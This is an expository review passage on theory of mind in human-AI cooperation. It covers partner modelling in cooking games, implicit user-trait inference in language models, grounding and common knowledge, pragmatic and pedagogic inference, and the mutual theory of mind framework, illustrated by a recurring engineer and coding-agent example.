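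Developers had trained strong game-playing systems by having them play copies of themselves. Carroll and colleagues argued that this works in competitive games because an opponent who plays worse than expected only makes winning easier. In a cooperative game, a partner's mistake hurts both players, especially if the system did not expect it. In their illustration, a system chooses a move that will earn 8 points if its partner replies perfectly, but the partner replies badly and they earn 1.

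Researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens, and trained a network on some of these games to imitate human players. They then trained a cooking agent with this imitation as its partner. For comparison, they trained one agent with copies of itself and another with a population of different agents.

Sixty people recruited online each played with one type of agent. The agent that had practised with the imitation human earned more than the other two in three kitchens and about as much as the better of them in the remaining two. The other agents had learned rigid habits. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they usually went round in only one direction and kept bumping into their human partners until the people gave way, while the agent trained with the imitation could lead or follow.

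The agent's advantage was smaller with real people than with a simulated player. Carroll and colleagues suspected this was because people learn to work around an awkward partner, which the simulated player could not do. If so, comparing scores understates the effect of the agent's training, because the person does some of the adapting for the agent.

The imitation's erratic play, rather than its resemblance to people, may have helped the agent by preparing it for a wider variety of situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, because training with a varied population should have had the same effect and did not, but they could not rule it out. Later researchers have tried both varied and human-like partners. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) describes a method that trains with partners saved at different stages of their own learning, and so of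 different skill, and also tests partners generated from records of human play.

A wrong model can be worse than a vague one. Carroll and colleagues also built an agent that planned each move using a model of its partner. It did well with an exact model of the simulated player it was cooking with, but it sometimes got stuck in a loop when its model was an imitation learned from other games.

The imitation human was also the same for every player. It represented how people generally behave in that kitchen, which helps an agent work with a stranger but doesn't capture how this engineer differs from other engineers.

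### Guessing who the user is

Language models can learn about a person from what they write, and sometimes what the model learns is stored in a written record. Jisu Kim, Mahimul Islam and Ashok Goel describe an example in *ToM4AI 2026*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026). Their system, SAMI, has introduced students to one another on an online master's course at Georgia Tech for ten semesters. It extracts hobbies, locations and interests from students' introductory posts and looks for matches. If a student writes that she works in Atlanta but was born in Seoul, SAMI may record Seoul as her current location and recommend the wrong people. Because the error is in a written record, she can point it out, and SAMI can find the entry and replace it.

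Other guesses exist only in the model's internal states, where the user cannot see them. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, studied this implicit personalisation in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. They generated 14,000 conversations from templates, in which a simulated user introduced themselves and then asked six questions about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. Only some of the simulated users stated their age, gender, race or social class. The topics were either neutral or stereotypically associated with some group.

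The researchers questioned the models and used probes, simple classifiers that detect a trait from a model's internal activity, to find out what the models had inferred about the user. When the user had not stated the trait, stereotypical topics had a large effect. After conversations about topics stereotypically associated with Asian people, the probe classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of cases for Google's Gemma 2, compared with 7.4% after neutral conversations. For Meta's Llama 3.1, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%.

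The models hardly ever revealed these guesses when asked directly, naming the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time in response to questions such as "What is my race?" Indirect requests revealed more. After one such conversation, Llama responded to a request for a story about a festival "from my culture" by writing about Korean street food and K-pop.

A probe shows only that the information is present, and the model may never use it. Gemma's probe also gave increasingly random readings in the neutral conversations, so its exact percentages may not be reliable. But the festival story shows that at least some of these guesses affect what the user receives. Neplenbroek and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a model gave longer and more detailed answers to users it took to be men than to women.

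Even after users stated their gender, Llama's internal states pointed to the wrong one for up to 38.6% of those who then talked about interests stereotypical of another gender. With Gemma, such topics also increased mentions of the wrong gender in replies to indirect questions by 8 to 26 percentage points.

A hobby can support a weak guess about a user's gender when nothing else is known, but it is an error to let many such guesses outweigh the user's plain statement. Inverse planning suggests how this could happen. Suppose a user says he is a man, which makes the odds 99 to 1 that he is, and suppose an interest in clothing design is three times as common among women as among men. One such hobby lowers the odds to 33 to 1, still a 97% chance that he is a man. But if a system treats six similar hobbies as independent clues, it will divide the odds by 3 six times, and the chance will fall to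 12%. People who like clothing design often like related things too, so the six hobbies together are much weaker evidence than this calculation assumes. Neplenbroek and colleagues did not test whether their models make this mistake.

The researchers chose mostly American stereotypes and tested small models, so the percentages do not apply directly to a current coding agent. An agent could still make the same kind of mistake. If the engineer asks basic questions about the build server, which another team normally maintains, the agent might assume she is a beginner and explain her own payment module to her.

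### Early tests of theory of mind

A system can guess someone's tastes without having theory of mind. Psychologists first tested language models for theory of mind with tasks written for children. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes two results that started much of the debate. In one, Michal Kosinski had a research assistant write forty new false-belief tasks, so that models could not have memorised them, and found that OpenAI's GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do.

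Tomer Ullman made small changes to false-belief tasks. In the standard version of one task, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still answered that the person would believe the label, apparently because it had learned how such stories usually end.

Strachan and colleagues (2024) tested people and language models on a broader set of tasks, covering false beliefs, indirect requests, irony and faux pas. According to Cuzzolin's summary, Llama 2 beat people only at faux pas. Cuzzolin adds that most researchers have reached sceptical conclusions about theory of mind in language models.

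Much of that scepticism is based on models that companies replaced long ago. Sceptics also tend to treat theory of mind as one ability, but it involves at least three: identifying what someone believes, representing that belief internally, and using it to predict what they will do or decide how to respond. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) covers internal representation, which van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) discuss in a separate chapter from behaviour in their textbook, *Agentic Large Language Models*. A system can show one of these abilities without another. ToMnet at first predicted the actions of mistaken agents but could not report their beliefs, and Neplenbroek's models represented traits that they did not mention when asked.

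### Knowing a belief and using it

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, found the opposite pattern, in which models identified beliefs but failed to use them. One of their tests asks up to three questions about the same short story: what a character knows, what the character will do, and whether what they did was sensible. In the engineer's case, the first question might be whether she knows that the outside library updated overnight, and the second whether she will now look at the library or undo her own change.

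Llama 3.1 8B answered 99.4% of the questions about mental states correctly but only 28.9% of those about behaviour. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would have scored about 50%. The much lower score on behaviour suggests that the model was consistently predicting what the characters would do if they knew the facts. Reporting only its average across all three kinds of question, 51.5%, would have hidden this gap.

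Reminding the model of the character's mental state before asking about behaviour raised its score from 28.9% to 63.2%. Brief extra training on a related question brought it to 69.7%. Much of the failure could therefore be corrected, but worked examples had mixed effects, raising the model's score for predicting behaviour to 66.0% and lowering its score for judging behaviour from 26.2% to 14.0%.

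The size of the gap also depends on the test. On another set of stories, the three models that Saxena and colleagues studied were at most 8.5 percentage points better at the question about attitudes than at applying beliefs. All three were small open models, so these results are weak evidence of how often the strongest systems make the same mistake.

The effect of the reminder may help explain why the second agent in *ToM-SWE* was useful. A coding agent could in principle work out the user's intentions from the conversation, but it may be more likely to use them if they are written out just before it acts.

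### Beliefs that change

The stories in most tests don't change while the model answers, but the engineer's beliefs change during the evening. Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2026), in *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem*, tested whether language models can follow such changes. In one of their conversations, a customer assumes that a restaurant takes same-day bookings, then learns that it requires 24 hours' notice. The models answered four-option multiple-choice questions about what the customer believes now, what he believed before, and when he changed his mind.

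| What the question asked about | Average of six models | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| When a belief changed | 67.5% | 76.1% |
| The belief after the change | 63.9% | 71.3% |
| What one person thought another believed | 47.2% | 62.0% |
| A false belief | 44.7% | 59.2% |
| The belief before the change | 27.7% | 40.9% |

Guessing would score 25%, so on average the models could barely recall what a person used to believe. Llama 3.1 8B scored 12.1%, which suggests that it often gave the newer belief instead. Nguyen and colleagues compare this to human memory, where recent information makes older information harder to recall.

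An agent needs to remember what a person believed earlier to make sense of what she did then. Suppose the engineer undid half of her payment change at six o'clock and learned about the library at seven. If the agent remembers only what she believes now, the half-finished edit will look deliberate, and the agent may leave the payment module broken.

A language model generated these conversations by following a script, and automatic checks filtered the questions. Nguyen and colleagues have not yet measured how well people answer them. They tested older or smaller models, including GPT-4o mini, so their result supports the claim that remembering past beliefs is a separate skill more strongly than the claim that current agents lack it.

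### Coordinating without talking

A stronger test is whether a model can act on what its partner knows. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) had two language models try to choose the same word from a list of four without communicating. Each model played someone with a particular profession. One word was related to the first player's profession, one to the second's, one loosely to both, and one was a common word unrelated to either.

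Imagine a baker and a florist who see the words "oven", "bouquet", "wedding" and "house". The best choice depends on what they know about each other:

- If both know the other's profession, "wedding" is the natural meeting point.
- If the baker knows that the other player is a florist, but the florist knows nothing about the baker, both should choose "bouquet". The florist has no reason to think of ovens or weddings, and the baker should realise this.
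- If neither knows the other's profession, they should ignore their own and choose "house".

Fourteen models each played 90 games in which the instructions told both players exactly who knew what. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the only frontier model tested, made the expected choice nearly every time when one or both players knew the other's profession. When only one player knew, most of the other models made the expected choice in about 20% to 30% of games. When neither knew, almost all the models failed unless the instructions told them to think about the other player's knowledge, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled without that instruction.

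The models failed mainly because they lost track of who knew what. Typically, the player who knew both professions overlooked that the other player did not, as if the baker had chosen "oven" or "wedding". Asking the weaker models to reason about their partner often did not help, because their reasoning contradicted what the instructions said. An engineer's agent would make the same error if it read about the library update in a log, assumed she knew about it too, and reported only that it had "rolled back to yesterday's version", which she might take to mean her code.

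The third case is less clear than the other two. Neither "bouquet" nor "house" has anything to do with baking, so the baker has no obvious reason to prefer "house", and some of the models' failures there may be because the right answer is debatable. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the scenarios and judged all the models' reasoning, which may have helped it a little.

Gemini's success still shows that a language model can do more than repeat the ending of a familiar story. But each model seems to have played with a copy of itself, and two copies of Gemini are likely to choose the same word when the engineer might have chosen another. The cooking agents that had trained with copies of themselves did well together but much worse with people.

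## Models of the other's model

Rocca and colleagues gave language models a word game in which the baker had to know whether the florist knew that she was a baker. This required a second-order model, which two parties may need even when they agree about all the facts.

Suppose the coding agent finds the library update in a log while the engineer hears about it from a colleague. Both know what broke the build, so they share a model of the problem by Jonker and colleagues' definition, which counts matching answers about the task. But neither knows that the other knows. The engineer writes an explanation the agent doesn't need, and the agent delays a one-line repair to talk her out of undoing her edit.

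### Common knowledge

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class whose instructor is going to be late. Each student may have heard this privately and think that nobody else has. If one student says it aloud, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end, which makes it common knowledge. The philosopher David Lewis gave the first full analysis of the idea in *Convention* (1969).

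The extra layers can change what people do. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, two guests at a barbecue have sauce on their faces. Each can see the other's face but not her own, so both already know that somebody is messy. The cook announces that at least one guest is messy and says he will ring a bell repeatedly until every messy guest has wiped her face. At the first ring nobody moves. Each messy guest then reasons that if her own face were clean, the other would have seen no sauce anywhere, realised that she herself must be messy, and wiped her face. Both therefore wipe their faces at the second ring. The announcement made a difference because, until the cook spoke, neither could be sure that the other knew anyone was messy.

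Ordinary phrases seem to depend on common knowledge too. In an example from *Definite reference and mutual knowledge* (Clark and Marshall, 1981), Ann asks Bob whether he has seen the film showing at the Roxy tonight. The early edition of the newspaper listed *A Day at the Races*, and a later edition corrected this to *Monkey Business*. If only Ann has seen the correction, Bob will think of the wrong film. If both have seen it but Bob does not know that Ann has, he will probably still think she means *A Day at the Races*. Clark and Marshall used pencil marks in the newspaper and a glance in a mirror to add more layers of knowledge about what the other knows, and Bob could misunderstand the question at each layer. Ann would apparently have to check an endless list of conditions before speaking, yet people ask such questions within seconds.

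Clark and Marshall thought people might sometimes check just the first few conditions, but not normally, because such statements are so hard to keep straight. They preferred an explanation they took from Lewis and the philosopher Stephen Schiffer, in which people look for one piece of evidence that supports the whole list. Suppose Ann and Bob sit with a candle between them and each sees the other looking at it. Ann only has to assume that Bob is paying attention at the same moment and reasons as she does. She could then work out any condition on the list, so she doesn't need to check each one.

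The weaker the evidence, the more the two have to assume. A chat window gives weaker evidence than the candle, because a message can be on the engineer's screen without her having read it. The agent can also rely on what every member of a community knows, so it doesn't need to tell a professional programmer what a failing test is. But this works only if each knows that the other belongs to that community.

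### How conversation avoids the regress

According to *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991), people in a conversation try to reach a mutual belief that the listener has understood well enough for their current purposes. Clark and Brennan call this process grounding because it adds what someone has said to the common ground. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes common ground as the sum of a group's common knowledge, beliefs, assumptions and perceptions, and as a property of the group rather than of any one member.

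A contribution to a conversation has a presentation phase, in which one person says something, and an acceptance phase, in which the other gives evidence of having understood it. In one recorded exchange, Alan asked Barbara whether she and her husband had a car, stumbling over the last word. She said "have a car?", he said "yeah", and she said no. Clark and Brennan count all of this as a single question because Alan had not managed to ask it until Barbara understood it.

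No conversation could move on if every acknowledgement needed its own acknowledgement, but Clark and Brennan point out that some evidence of understanding needs no separate reply. Barbara's "no" answers the question and also shows that she understood it. Continued attention works the same way. If the engineer tells the agent to run the payment tests and it starts running them, she can see that it understood.

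Acting immediately is a bad way to show understanding when a mistake would be serious. Callers to British directory enquiries repeated the telephone number back to the operator more than 70% of the time, because one wrong digit makes a number useless. Likewise, an agent told to delete "the old branch" should name the branch before deleting it.

Grounding also depends on the medium. A nod takes almost no effort face to face, but in a typed exchange it requires a message. Clark and Brennan argued that when taking turns requires a lot of effort, people try to do more in each turn. A coding agent that works for an hour between messages is an extreme case. Its report may present twenty decisions at once, and if the engineer replies "thanks", the agent cannot tell which of them she has understood, let alone accepted.

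### Reading a choice of words

Speakers leave much unsaid, and listeners fill it in by considering why the speaker chose those words. Frank and Goodman (2012) modeled this inference mathematically in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, starting from the idea that speakers are informative, but no more than they need to be. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) describes a literal listener, who rules out only what the words rule out; a speaker, who chooses words with that listener in mind; and a pragmatic listener, who interprets the words by considering how such a speaker would choose them.

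Suppose the agent can send the engineer a plain summary of the repair or one with figures, and at first thinks she is equally likely to want either. She asks for "the summary", which fits both, though she could have asked for "the summary with figures", which fits only the second.

- A literal listener gives each version a probability of 0.5.
- A speaker with this listener in mind uses each phrase in proportion to its chance of getting her the right version. If she wants the plain one, only "the summary" is true, so she always says that. If she wants figures, "the summary" has a 0.5 chance of working and the longer phrase is certain to work, so she says "the summary" with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 1), or 1/3.
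- A pragmatic listener compares these two probabilities and concludes that she wants the plain version with probability 1 / (1 + 1/3), or 0.75.

To reach 0.75, the agent needs a model of her model, because it has to assume that she considered how a listener would take her words. She may instead have picked at random among the phrases that are true. In that case, she would say "the summary" half the time when she wants figures, and the right probability would be 1 / (1 + 1/2), or about 0.67.

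The difference matters when the agent has to decide whether to ask. Suppose that sending the right version saves her 10 minutes, sending the wrong one wastes 25, and asking first does neither. The agent should then send the plain version without asking only if it is at least 71% sure (25/35). With the wrong second-order model, it is 75% sure and sends the plain version, whereas it would have asked if it had the right model.

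Further layers of reasoning make the agent more confident, although she has said nothing more. If it assumes that she expects a pragmatic listener, the probability rises to 0.83, and one more layer raises it to 0.88. According to *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (2024), researchers who study people mostly stop at a speaker who has a pragmatic listener in mind.

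### Learning what a person values

People's actions can be informative in the same way, and can show what people value as well as what they mean. Someone who knows that a robot is learning from her has a reason to teach it, but inverse planning usually treats a person as acting alone.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes cooperation between a human and a robot as a two-player game. Both receive the same reward, but only the human knows what it depends on. At each step, both see the state of the world, act, and see what the other did. The robot always aims to maximise the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be. If it learns that the human wants coffee, it tries to get her some and does not start wanting coffee itself.

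In their example the two make office supplies. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The reward is

θ × paperclips + (1 − θ) × staples

where θ is how much she values paperclips relative to staples. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she very slightly prefers staples. Left to herself she would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects her to act this way would conclude that θ is somewhere below 0.5, take the average, 0.25, and make 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she earns only 1.00, but the robot concludes that she is indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. By giving up 0.02 now she gains 4.1 later. The same calculation favours one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

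The best way to do a task and the best way to teach it can differ, and a robot that treats every action as an expert's best move will misread a good teacher. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016) proved that the best pair of strategies for the human and the robot can be found by solving a planning problem with a single decision-maker. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) made larger games solvable and removed the need to assume a perfectly rational human. But the 2016 solution assumes that the human and the robot agree on their strategies before the game starts, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit real people and robots cannot do.

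Without such an agreement, the robot has beliefs about her goal, she has beliefs about the robot's beliefs, and so on without end. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, looked for a fixed point, meaning a way for her to act and a way for the robot to interpret her actions that each make sense given the other. They assumed that she usually, but not always, picks the best action:

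P(action | goal, robot's belief) ∝ exp(β × Q)

Here Q is how well the team can expect to do after that action, and β is how reliably she chooses well. The robot multiplies its belief in each goal by this probability. Q depends on how the robot will interpret the action, so Q and the robot's interpretation have to be solved together.

Fisac and colleagues simulated a kitchen shared by a human and a robot. The human wants soup, which needs puréed tomatoes, toasted bread and no spinach. The robot thinks she wants salad, which needs chopped spinach. She can chop and slice, but only the robot can purée or toast. On her second turn she waits. If the robot assumes she acts as though it already knows the recipe, it does not work out that she wants soup. A pragmatic robot reasons that she would have added the spinach to confirm it if she had wanted salad, so she must want soup.

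With four possible recipes, the teams made the right meal this often:

| How reliably the human chooses | Robot ignores teaching | Robot expects teaching |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Always chooses the best action | 71% | 100% |

These figures show how much a robot could gain from a good second-order model. They don't measure the gain with real people, because the human in the right-hand column was a program that behaved exactly as the robot assumed. Even then, there may be several fixed points. For example, if a red button and a blue button can each request a red or a blue object, pressing blue to request red works as long as both players expect it. People would match each button to the object of the same color, and Fisac and colleagues thought that robots would have to learn to do the same.

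### Which mistake is safer

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked what happens when a robot is wrong about whether a person is teaching it. In their example, a robot tries to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed by watching a person walk to a goal. If it is allowed, a literal person, who simply does the task, is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If the person takes the pavement, a robot that assumes she is teaching will therefore be sure that the grass is forbidden, but one that assumes she is literal will conclude only that it is probably forbidden.

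Their literal robot corresponds to the agent that reached 0.67 for the plain summary. It is not the literal listener who stayed at 0.5, because it does take account of how she chooses. The table shows the average number of minutes the agent saves the engineer per request, counting requests for figures as well:

| | She picks any true phrase | She chooses words to be understood |
|---|---|---|
| Agent assumes she picks any true phrase | 2.5 | 3.3 |
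| Agent assumes she chooses words to be understood | 1.25 | 4.2 |

Treating a careful speaker as a careless one still saves 3.3 minutes, while the opposite mistake saves only 1.25. Milli and Dragan proved that this order holds in every game in which both players want the same outcome. The proof takes three steps, here with the numbers from the table:

1. An agent that expects careful speech is by definition the best partner for a careful speaker, so 4.2 is at least as high as 3.3.
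2. Careful speech is at least as good as careless speech when the agent expects the careless kind, so 3.3 is at least as high as 2.5.
3. An agent that expects careless speech is the best partner for a careless speaker, so 2.5 is at least as high as 1.25.

The proof compares the two mistakes but does not show that literal interpretation is always the better choice. In the summary example, the agent should assume careful speech if it is more than 60% likely.

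Milli and Dragan then had both kinds of robot infer the rules of a game from the recorded routes of 60 people in an earlier experiment. The participants moved through a grid towards a goal worth 10 points. The grid had tiles of three colours, and each colour was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, which gave eight possible sets of rules. In one condition, participants were asked only to score points. In the other, they were told that a learner would watch their route and that they would also earn the learner's points. Participants in this teaching condition tended to visit several safe colours and sometimes looped over them repeatedly.

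As the proof predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who were not teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. More surprisingly, the pedagogic robot did no better than the literal robot even with people who were teaching, and its accuracy was slightly but not significantly lower.

One reason may be that people teach inconsistently. The pedagogic model fit better than the literal model for only 70% of the teachers. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90% but was still higher than the literal robot's. Real people must therefore differ from the model in other ways nobody has identified.

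A more accurate model of the teachers did not help the pedagogic robot either. Milli and Dragan proved that one model can predict a person's actions better than another and still be worse for inferring her goal. Some actions reveal the goal under any reasonable model, while others are ambiguous. A model can predict well overall by getting the revealing actions right and still misjudge the ambiguous ones, which are the only actions where the inferred goal depends on the choice of model.

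This is better evidence about real people than the simulated kitchen, but the conditions made teaching difficult. The participants thought they were teaching another person, and they could not see what the learner had concluded or correct it. An engineer who sees the agent preparing the wrong summary, by contrast, can stop it. For an agent that knows little about its user, the sensible default is to assume that the user's choices are literal and to ask when the answer matters.

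### Explaining a plan by correcting the user's model

An agent can also use its model of the user's model to decide what to explain. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) argued in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* that most planning systems had explained their plans only in terms of their own models, which helps little if the user has a different one. They proposed that the system find the differences between the two models that make its plan look wrong to the user, and correct those.

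One example is a robot called Fetch, which has to carry a block across a room. It plans to pick up the block, tuck in its arm, move, and put the block down. The person watching thinks the robot can move with its arm out, so tucking looks unnecessary. The robot's model includes three things the person doesn't know: moving requires a tucked arm, moving requires a lowered torso, and tucking the arm also lowers the torso.

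The robot searches for an explanation by starting from the person's model and changing one item at a time to match its own. It can stop once its plan is the cheapest one in the corrected model:

cost of the plan in the corrected model = lowest possible cost in that model

Here a single correction, that moving requires a tucked arm, is enough. But the shortest explanation can stop working when the person learns more. If they later learn that moving also requires a lowered torso, but not that tucking the arm lowers it, the plan will seem to be missing a step. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no further correction can undo it. Telling the person every difference between their model and the robot's would guarantee this, but for a real robot the list could be very long.

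The engineer may wonder why the agent wants to restore yesterday's library when she could just undo her edit. The agent could answer her with "The library update broke the build, not your edit" and leave out everything else it knows about the release. Several explanations may be equally short, but *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that users value some more than others even when they are equivalent in theory.

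Chakraborti and colleagues assumed that the robot already has the person's model and that the person can find the best plan as well as the robot can. In practice, the robot has to estimate the person's model, and a wrong estimate will lead it to correct a mistake the person has not made. Their preliminary tests measured how efficiently their algorithms produced explanations, not whether anyone understood them.

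The method also brings the person's model closer to the robot's, whether or not the robot is right. Chakraborti and colleagues allow the person to dispute an explanation and have the robot's model changed instead, which seems essential. They also permit only corrections that match the robot's own model, because otherwise the same search could produce a convincing lie.

### Whether language models build common ground

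Language models would need to establish common ground with people for any of this to work well, but Shaikh and colleagues found that the models tend to presume it. Two experiments from 2026 tested language models directly with human partners.

*LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (2026) used a matching task that Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs gave to people in 1986. A director describes objects so that a matcher can pick them out, and the pair repeats the task with the same objects over several rounds. As common ground builds up, a figure first described as "the person ice skating that has two arms" can become just "the skater". The experiment paired people and vision-language models (which handle both images and text) in every combination of the two roles, and found that the models ground differently from people.

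*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) found that pairs of people and pairs of models formed conventions, but mixed pairs did not. One possible reason is that producing words takes a model little effort, so shorthand is less useful to it. Training may help. In a 2025 experiment that the paper describes, vision-language models formed conventions with human listeners only after researchers trained them for both successful communication and short messages.

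*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examines whether grounding survives when an assistant compresses a conversation into a stored memory and acts on it in a later session. During a conversation, the assistant can look back to see who proposed something and whether the other accepted it. If the stored memory says only "skip the slow tests before a release", the assistant can't tell from it whether the engineer decided that or the assistant suggested it and received no reply.

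## Mutual theory of mind as a framework for design

If the coding agent has a stored note to skip the slow tests, but the engineer never decided that, someone has to notice and correct the mistake. *Mutual Theory of Mind for Human-AI Communication* (Wang and Goel, 2022) describes how this noticing and correcting could happen in ordinary conversation. Its framework is meant to help designers of AI systems see where a person and a machine come to understand each other and where that process can fail.

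### Three elements and three stages

Wang and Goel start from two ways communication goes wrong. The AI misunderstands the user, or the user misunderstands the AI. They borrow from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who saw conversation as an information game in which each person manages the impression they make on the other but also reveals things they did not mean to.

The framework has three elements:

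- Interpretation, which the 2022 paper calls perception, is what each party makes of the other. It includes second-order models. The agent may think the engineer wants the smallest repair that will get the release out, while she thinks it has taken her to want a thorough one.
- Feedback is anything one party says or does that the other can learn from. People adjust it to their listener. If the engineer believes the agent can't follow a long message, she will send a short command.
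- Mutuality means that each party's feedback changes the other's interpretation, and therefore the feedback that comes back. The short command may lead the agent to give a simple answer, which confirms the engineer's belief that it can't handle anything complicated.

These elements operate through three stages, which Wang and Goel call the construction, recognition and revision of the AI's theory of mind. They set no targets for these stages, but each stage's purpose implies what would count as success.

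| Stage | The engineer and her agent | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Construction: the AI forms a view of the user's mind | She asks it to get the build passing. It infers that she doesn't mind losing today's edit. | Its view matches what she wants and believes. |
| Recognition: the user works out that view from the AI's response | It proposes to undo the edit, and she realises that it thinks she can do without it. | Her idea of its view matches the view it has. |
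| Revision: the user responds and the AI updates its view | She replies that the customer needs the edit. It looks for another cause and confirms that the edit will stay. | It corrects the part that was wrong, and she can see that it has. |

In this example, construction fails but the conversation still succeeds, because the engineer can see the agent's mistake in its proposal. If the agent had undone the edit without asking, she could not have recognised the mistake until the customer complained. Wang and Goel also want the AI to tell the user how it has revised its view, since otherwise the user can't know whether a correction worked.

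All three stages are about the AI's model of the person. The person forms her model of the AI during recognition, as she infers what it can do and how it works, but the framework has no separate stage for correcting that model. This is a gap because an update to the AI can make her model wrong.

### Reading students' opinions of Jill Watson

In *Qiaosi Wang*, a profile on the website of the education research institute AI-ALOE, Wang traces the idea to 2019. She and her colleagues at Georgia Tech had deployed a virtual teaching assistant called Jill Watson and noticed that students had different beliefs about what it could do. They wondered whether Jill could detect these beliefs and correct the mistaken ones.

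In *Towards Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Interaction*, Wang, Saha and colleagues (2021) tested whether detection was possible. For ten weeks, Jill answered questions about deadlines, exams and assignments on the public forum of an online class with 376 students. Jill matched each question to a prepared answer based on the syllabus and could not learn from the replies. The researchers did not tell students how it worked until the surveys were over.

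Every two weeks, students could rate how humanlike, intelligent and likeable they found Jill. Ratings of humanlikeness and intelligence changed by about a third of a standard deviation between the second survey and the fifth, although Jill had not changed. Usable responses fell from 201 to 164 between those surveys, so some of the change in ratings may be due to which students kept answering.

Wang and colleagues then compared students' posts to Jill during each period with the ratings the same students gave at the end of it, using 551 pairs of posts and ratings.

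| Feature of the posts | How the researchers measured it | Ratings of Jill when the feature was higher |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Number of different words per post | Lower on all three scales |
| Complexity | Average word length | Lower on all three |
| Readability | School grade needed to understand the text | Higher on all three |
| Sentiment | Score from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive) | Higher for intelligence and likeability |
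| Diversity | How much a student's posts differed in meaning | Higher for humanlikeness |
| Adaptability | Similarity in meaning between question and answer | Higher on all three |

The result for length and complexity surprised the researchers, who had expected students to write more elaborate posts to an assistant they thought was clever. The researchers suggest that elaborate questions made Jill fail, which lowered the ratings.

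Together with the week and each student's usual post length, these features accounted for 85% of the variation in humanlikeness ratings, 93% for intelligence and 95% for likeability. These figures are implausibly high. The researchers tested their statistical models on the same data they used to fit them, so the percentages do not show how well the models would predict a new student's ratings. The three ratings also correlated with one another at only 0.51 to 0.74, which is odd if much the same combination of features explains almost all the variation in each.

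One possible explanation is technical. The published results list no constant term, the baseline that a regression normally adds to every prediction. Without one, software often measures variation from zero instead of from the average rating. Suppose ratings average 3.5 out of 5 with a standard deviation of 0.8. A model that predicted 3.5 for every student would then appear to explain 95% of the variation:

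1 − 0.8² / (3.5² + 0.8²) ≈ 0.95

The readability result is also hard to interpret. A higher score on the index means that a text is harder to read, so students whose questions were harder to read gave Jill better ratings. Wang and colleagues instead take the result as evidence that easier questions got better answers. The index rises with word length, which is also their measure of complexity, but the two features are related to the ratings in opposite directions. The regression may not have been able to separate their effects.

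It is still plausible that students' wording contains some information about what they think of an assistant. But adaptability depends on Jill's answer as well as the student's question, so it may only show that students liked Jill more when its answers were relevant. The ratings also leave out much of what an AI would need to know. For example, an agent could correctly infer that the engineer finds it intelligent and still not know whether she thinks it has run the slow tests.

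### When the AI gets the person wrong

A later version of the framework paper adds research on recognition, the stage at which users learn what an AI has concluded about them. Wang, Anyi and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating AI Fallibility*, interviewed 20 people and ran a survey experiment with 198 about an AI that misjudged students' personalities when matching them into teams. The research used a "Wizard of Oz" set-up, in which researchers produce responses that participants attribute to a machine.

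People made sense of the mistakes by thinking of the AI as working like a machine, a human or magic. Some trusted it too much, and others rationalised or forgave the mistakes. People's prior knowledge of AI affected how their trust changed after a mistake, but not how their social perceptions of the AI changed.

Overtrust is a problem for the framework because the agent corrects its notes only if the user objects. If the notes wrongly describe the engineer as careless about testing, she may wonder whether the agent has noticed something she hasn't. If she says nothing, the mistake stays in the notes.

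Neither the Jill Watson study nor the personality research tested revision. SAMI, the system that introduces students to one another, can replace a wrong city when a student points it out. Students can easily spot that mistake, but they may be less sure whether an AI is wrong about their personality.

In *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) examined mutuality in 23,400 conversations in which language models played both the users and the assistants. They labelled each message by whether its writer treated itself or the other party as having a mind. For example, a user who asks "What do you think?" treats the assistant as having a mind, and an assistant that begins its answer with "I think" treats itself as having one.

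Users influenced assistants more than assistants influenced users. Assistants presented themselves as having a mind 10.9 percentage points more often after a user had treated them as having one, while users treated the assistant as having a mind only 2.1 points more often after it had presented itself that way. Yan and colleagues point out that asking for an opinion invites a first-person answer, so part of the difference may come from the ordinary pattern of question and answer.

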